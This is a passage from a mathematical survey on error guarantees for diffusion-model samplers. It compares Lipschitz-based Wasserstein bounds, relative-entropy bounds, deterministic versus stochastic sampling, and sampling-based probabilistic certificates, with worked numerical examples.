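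exp(½∫(2κ + 1) dt).

By this formula, errors shrink only where κ < −1/2. The extra 1 comes from the proof, which uses 2|Δ||e| ≤ |Δ|² + |e|² to separate the distance Δ between trajectories from the drift error e. The earlier derivation for a learned differential equation avoids the extra 1 by dividing by |Δ| instead. For κ = 0, a constant drift error ε and ten units of time, Nemeth's bound is about 148ε, while the earlier derivation gives 10ε.

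Dupuis, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Tightening the Score Matching Gap for Diffusion Models*, combine a one-sided bound on the learned score with dissipativity, which means that the drift points inwards far from the origin. For the stochastic sampler, they obtain a W₁ bound in which an error at noise time t is weighted by exp(−∫₀ᵗ c_s ds), so errors at high noise count less than errors close to the data. They use reflection coupling, which gives two copies of the process mirrored random noise so that the copies tend to meet. This can produce contraction even when the one-sided constant is positive, but it doesn't work for a deterministic sampler. Most of their other bounds are in relative entropy.

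Guaranteeing that some constant exists is easy. *FréchetFlow* (2026) assumes both a two-sided and a one-sided bound on its learned field, and multiplies the learning error by a factor that depends on the one-sided bound. According to the paper, the conditions hold for any finite feedforward network with fixed weights and Lipschitz activations, and the two-sided bound can always be used as the one-sided bound.

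It is hard to find a bound small enough to be useful in an exponent. For the ten-layer network that Scaman and Virmaux tested, the product bound was 19,248, while the largest value they found on a grid was 17.1. If a velocity field had these two-sided Lipschitz constants L for one unit of time, the factor e^L would be about 10^8,359 for the first and 3×10⁷ for the second.

Training longer does not necessarily improve the bound. If the learning error halves while the integrated constant rises by 0.7, the bound stays about the same. Similarly, Cont notes that vanishing training error along a sequence of networks guarantees convergence only if the networks' regularity constants stay bounded. The usual training loss does not ensure this, so it has to be enforced through the architecture or a penalty, or checked separately.

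### Amplification at realistic errors

Cont also derives a bound from the two-sided constant of the true field. It needs no bound on the learned score's derivatives, but it uses the largest score error at any x rather than the average error that training measures. For data within a distance R of the origin and a sampler that stops at noise time δ, the amplification factor is of order

exp(C·R²/δ²) or √(T/δ)·exp(C·R²/δ),

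where C is a constant. The first expression comes from the maximum of the two-sided constant over time, and the second from its integral.

With R = 1, T = 1, δ = 0.01 and the noising process dX = dW, Cont's formulas give:

| Constant of the true field | Bound on the amplification factor |
| --- | --- |
| Two-sided, maximum over time | about 10^2,171 |
| Two-sided, integrated | 3×10²² |
| One-sided, integrated | 3×10²⁰ |

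The last row follows from the same formula for the score's Jacobian, which is −1/t times the identity plus a positive term of at most R²/t². A two-sided bound adds the sizes of the two terms, while a one-sided bound lets them partly cancel. This cancellation makes the factor T/δ = 100 times smaller but leaves the large exponential unchanged. Data consisting of only the points 1 and −1 reach the one-sided value exactly. Even with that constant, guaranteeing a final error of 0.1 would require a score error of roughly 10⁻²¹.

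A second bound in Cont's paper assumes only that the field's derivatives are finite in an average sense, which is weaker than the Lipschitz condition. It limits the volume of starting points whose true and learned trajectories end more than η apart. When the velocity error averaged over space, E, is small, this volume is at most a constant divided by log(1 + η/√E). For η = 0.1, reducing E from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² lowers the bound by a factor of only 2.5. This logarithmic rate is essentially the best possible under the weaker condition.

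The error E weights all locations equally, whereas the training loss gives little weight to places where noisy data are rare. Converting one into the other introduces a factor that grows exponentially as the lowest noise level falls. Cont concludes that neither bound is quantitatively useful at realistic training errors.

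## Can a guarantee do without a worst-case constant?

A weaker guarantee can avoid a worst-case constant. It can average the growth of errors over the trajectories a sampler follows, or compare probability distributions instead of trajectories. It can also allow a small fraction of inputs to violate the bound.

### Stability on average

The bound exp(∫osL dt) uses the worst pair of points at every moment, but two given trajectories may never form such a pair. Strasman, Surendran and Le Corff (2026), in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Score-based Generative Models*, therefore assume stability only on average. They study diffusion models trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps using random batches of data.

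Their proof uses a coupling, which means running two random processes together so that one can subtract them. X is the exact reversed process, which follows the true score, and Y is the learned sampler. Their starting points are paired as in the definition of W₂, and both receive the same random noise. For the process dX = −X dt + √2 dW, the noise cancels in X − Y, so only the drifts change the distance. If b_t is the learned drift, the condition is

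E[(X_t − Y_t)·(b_t(X_t) − b_t(Y_t))] ≤ ℓ_t·E|X_t − Y_t|²,

where E averages over the starting points and the noise. The number ℓ_t then replaces the one-sided constant in the exponent of the W₂ bound.

A global one-sided bound appears only in a separate lemma, as one way to satisfy this condition. The lemma covers a two-layer ReLU network that predicts the clean data from a noisy input. If ν is the network's one-sided constant at noise time s, one can take

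ℓ = 1 + 2(e^(−s)ν − 1)/(1 − e^(−2s)).

Strasman and colleagues expect this choice to be conservative, because it covers pairs of points that the coupled processes rarely or never reach. The rate is also sensitive to errors in ν, which the lemma bounds by a product of weight norms. At s = 0.01, the rate is about 0 if ν = 1, but using a bound of 2 instead raises it to about 100.

The field f(x) = −x + 20 ReLU(x − 1) − 20 ReLU(x − 1.001) from the first section shows how much averaging can help. Its one-sided constant is 19, but its last two terms together rise by only 0.02. Two points a distance r apart therefore satisfy

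(x − y)·(f(x) − f(y)) ≤ −r² + 0.02r.

If the root-mean-square distance between the two processes is 0.1, the average rate is at most −0.8. If the distance is 0.01, this argument only shows that the average rate is at most 1, and pairs that lie entirely inside the steep interval separate at rate 19.

However, nobody can measure ℓ_t from generated samples, because simulating X requires the true score. The rate also depends on the trained network and the sampler's time steps. Strasman and colleagues prove that a finite ℓ_t exists for each trained two-layer network, but they must assume it is negative on average to get a bound in which errors shrink.

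Learning theorists have made a similar change for a different purpose. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) replaces L with an average when measuring how hard a function is to learn, because a single pair of points can make L arbitrarily large.

### Comparing distributions instead of trajectories

For stochastic samplers, one can avoid the learned network's Lipschitz constant by measuring error with relative entropy. The relative entropy KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over samples from P. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event, is at most √(KL/2).

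Suppose the exact and the learned sampler are both at x and take a step of length h. Each adds Gaussian noise of variance 2h to every coordinate. If the score error at x is e(x), the means of the two steps differ by 2h·e(x). Two Gaussians with the same variance v and means a distance m apart have relative entropy m²/(2v), which here is h|e(x)|². The relative entropies of successive steps add up, so for whole paths

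KL(exact paths ‖ learned paths) = ∫₀ᵀ E|e_t(X_t)|² dt,

where X follows the exact process. Girsanov's theorem gives this formula in continuous time. Keeping only the end points of the paths can't increase the relative entropy, so the integral also bounds the error of the generated samples.

No Lipschitz constant of the network appears because each step compares the two samplers at the same point. For example, with standard Gaussian data and the previous section's learned score error of 0.001·sin(10⁶x), the one-sided constant of the stochastic sampler's drift is 1,999, which gives a factor of exp(9,995) for T = 5. But the integral above is at most 5×10⁻⁶, so the total variation error is below 0.0016.

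Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling is as easy as learning the score*, use this argument to prove that, up to a constant factor, the total variation error is at most

e^(−T)·√KL(data ‖ Gaussian) + L(√(dh) + m₂h)√T + ε√T.

Here ε is the root-mean-square score error, m₂ is the root-mean-square length of a data point, and L is the two-sided constant of the true score. L appears because the sampler holds the score fixed during each step, and the bound grows only linearly in L. The usual condition for applying Girsanov's theorem can fail in this setting, so Chen and colleagues use an approximation argument, which gives the path formula as an upper bound rather than an equality.

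This result assumes that ε is small. The training loss is not enough to determine ε, because the loss equals the squared error plus a constant that depends on the unknown data distribution.

A one-sided constant can still improve a relative-entropy bound. Dupuis and colleagues write the sampler's drift as −x plus a learned part with one-sided constant M, and multiply the squared error at each noise time by a weight of at most 1. For T = 5, the weight at the highest noise level is 0.06 for M = 0.5, 0.71 for M = 2 and above 0.999 for M = 1,000. A large constant therefore brings the weight on early errors close to 1 but doesn't amplify them. They also prove that some irregular scores make the unweighted bound almost exact, so improving it requires some information about the network.

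### Removing the true score's constant

Later work removed L from the bound or replaced it with a milder quantity. In *Nearly d-Linear Convergence Bounds for Diffusion Models via Stochastic Localization*, Benton, De Bortoli and colleagues (2023) assume only that the data have finite variance. The Jacobian of the true score depends on Σ, the covariance of the clean data given the noisy data, and they show that the average of Σ² is a known factor times the rate at which the average of Σ changes with the noise level. Integrating this relation over time limits the average size of the Jacobian, which is enough to bound the error from finite steps.

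*Optimal Convergence Analysis of DDPM for General Distributions* (Jiao, Zhou and Li, 2025) uses a constant that needs to hold only with high probability. Let J be the Jacobian of the true score. At noise variance τ, the paper requires τ‖J(x)‖ ≤ L for all but a fraction 1/d⁴ of noisy data points. Every Gaussian then has L = 1, however thin it is. For a mixture of H round Gaussian clusters, L is at most of order log(d)·log(H), however far apart the clusters are. The score is steep between clusters, which made the Wasserstein factor 3.1×10²⁰ in an earlier example, but this hardly affects L because noisy data rarely land there.

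The table compares the number of steps needed for a total variation error of ε, omitting constants and logarithms. The last column uses ε = 0.1 and Gaussian data in 65,536 dimensions whose thinnest direction has variance 10⁻⁴. The third result is from *A Sharp KL-Convergence Analysis for Diffusion Models under Minimal Assumptions* (Jain and Zhang, 2025).

| Result | Condition on the true score | Steps | Example |
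| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | two-sided constant L at every input | L²d/ε² | 7×10¹⁴ |
| Benton and colleagues | none | d/ε² | 7×10⁶ |
| Jain and Zhang | none | d/ε | 7×10⁵ |
| Jiao and colleagues | L with high probability | √d·min(√d, L)/ε | 2,560 |

The two results without a condition stop at a small positive noise level, so they compare the output with slightly noisy data. *Entropy-Based Dimension-Free Convergence and Loss-Adaptive Schedules for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that other proofs replace d with k when the data has a lower intrinsic dimension k.

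### Why the argument needs noise

The step-by-step calculation divides by the variance of the noise, so it breaks down for a deterministic sampler. There is a family of samplers between the two, with drift x + (1 + η)s and noise of variance 2ηh per step. All of them produce the same distributions if the score is exact. With a score error e, the relative entropy grows at the rate

(1 + η)²|e|²/(4η).

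This rate is smallest, |e|², at η = 1, the usual stochastic sampler. It is about 25 times larger at η = 0.01 and infinite at η = 0. Without noise, the starting point determines the whole path, so even a tiny difference in drift produces paths that the exact sampler never takes.

The end points can also have no overlap. In *A Sharp Convergence Theory for The Probability Flow ODEs of Diffusion Models*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) construct a learned score that makes the sampler's last step round its output down to a multiple of a small number a. If the data are standard Gaussian, the score error goes to zero with a, and the Wasserstein distance is at most a. But the total variation distance is 1 for every a, because the output lies on a grid and a Gaussian sample almost never does.

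To rule out such cases, Li and colleagues also assume that the learned score's Jacobian has a small average error. Rounding violates this assumption for every a, since the rounded output has slope 0 almost everywhere instead of 1. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound on total variation contains the average score error times √d and the average Jacobian error times d. *Unified Convergence Analysis for Score-Based Diffusion Models with Deterministic Samplers* (2024) requires only the error in the Jacobian's trace to be small. The trace determines how fast a flow compresses volume.

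A guarantee that uses these averages can still need a worst-case condition. *Minimax Optimality of the Probability Flow ODE for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the average Jacobian error, but also assumes that the learned score s satisfies osL(−s) ≤ 1/τ at noise variance τ, which ensures that each step is invertible. The true score always satisfies this bound, but a trained network may not.

Adding a little noise is another solution. Jain and Zhang's sampler follows the deterministic equation slightly too far towards the data, then adds enough noise to return to the intended noise level. If the deterministic step leaves a point a distance m from where it should be, noise of variance v turns that error into a relative entropy of m²/(2v).

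### Why total variation does not bound Wasserstein distance

Total variation measures how many samples are wrong, while Wasserstein distance also measures how far off they are. If a sampler is right 99% of the time and otherwise produces a point at distance M, its total variation error is at most 0.01, but its W₁ error is about 0.01·M.

A bounded output solves this in principle. If all true and generated samples lie within R of the origin, one can match them so that they differ only with probability TV, and then by at most 2R. This gives W₂ ≤ 2R√TV. Chen and colleagues stop the sampler early and project its output onto a ball to get a W₂ guarantee of this kind. The number of steps is of order

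d³R⁸·max(R, √d)⁴/ε¹²,

up to logarithms. This is polynomial, unlike the exponential bounds, but for d = 65,536, R = √d and ε = 1 it is about 2×10⁴³.

### Certificates from random inputs

Random testing can bound how often a condition fails. Suppose a fixed network violates a condition, such as λmax((J + Jᵀ)/2) ≤ ν, on a fraction p of inputs. The chance that n independent random inputs all miss the violations is

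(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−np).

If p is greater than ln(1/δ)/n, this chance is below δ. So if no violation appears, one can conclude with confidence 1 − δ that

p ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.0046. It doesn't depend on the dimension or the size of the network, and each test needs only one eigenvalue computation.

Such a result is often called a probabilistic certificate, but it does not bound the supremum. For the field with the narrow steep interval, a thousand random inputs from 0 to 10 can all pass the test osL ≤ −1. It is then correct to conclude that at most 0.46% of inputs fail the test, even though the true constant is 19. A 99% chance of finding a violation requires about 46,000 samples.

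The bound also applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. An attacker who chooses the input can search for a violation, for instance by following gradients, and needs only one. A vector field can cause the same problem without an attacker. Suppose all trajectories in the square [−1, 1]² eventually enter a disc of radius 0.01 where the field does not contract. Uniform samples will probably miss the disc, because it covers less than 0.01% of the square.

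One can instead sample pairs of whole trajectories and test whether they separate faster than a stated rate. If none of 1,000 pairs does, then with 99% confidence at most 0.46% of pairs drawn the same way do. This does not limit the average separation, because those few pairs could separate by any amount. Bounding the average requires a bound on the largest possible separation, which is again a worst-case quantity.

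### Training and stability

The calculation fails if the same samples were used in training, because the network may satisfy the condition only at those samples. The scenario approach, a method from optimisation, corrects for this when the training problem is convex, but the number of samples it needs grows with the number of adjustable parameters. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) applies this approach to neural certificates for stochastic differential equations. Its method first trains the network by any means, then adjusts some weights by linear programming on fresh samples. The sample size does not depend on the number of state variables, but a small chance of violation remains.

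Published work that applies such guarantees directly to contraction seems scarce. A close match is *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025), which uses noisy data to certify that all trajectories of a network of coupled systems approach one another. It also needs Lipschitz constants, which it estimates by computing slopes between nearby sampled points, taking the largest slope in each of many batches, and fitting a distribution to these maxima. Confidence in the estimate therefore depends on how well that distribution fits. For neural differential equations, *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) describes GoTube, a tool that estimates local expansion rates from samples and builds a tube that contains the trajectories with a stated probability.

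A guarantee for every input needs a limit on what happens between samples. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that the scenario approach gives only probabilistic guarantees, even for a deterministic system, whereas a Lipschitz constant can make them deterministic. When the field and the metric are polynomials, Preciado computes a valid constant from their coefficients. For a neural network, the constant has to come from the two-sided bounds described earlier.
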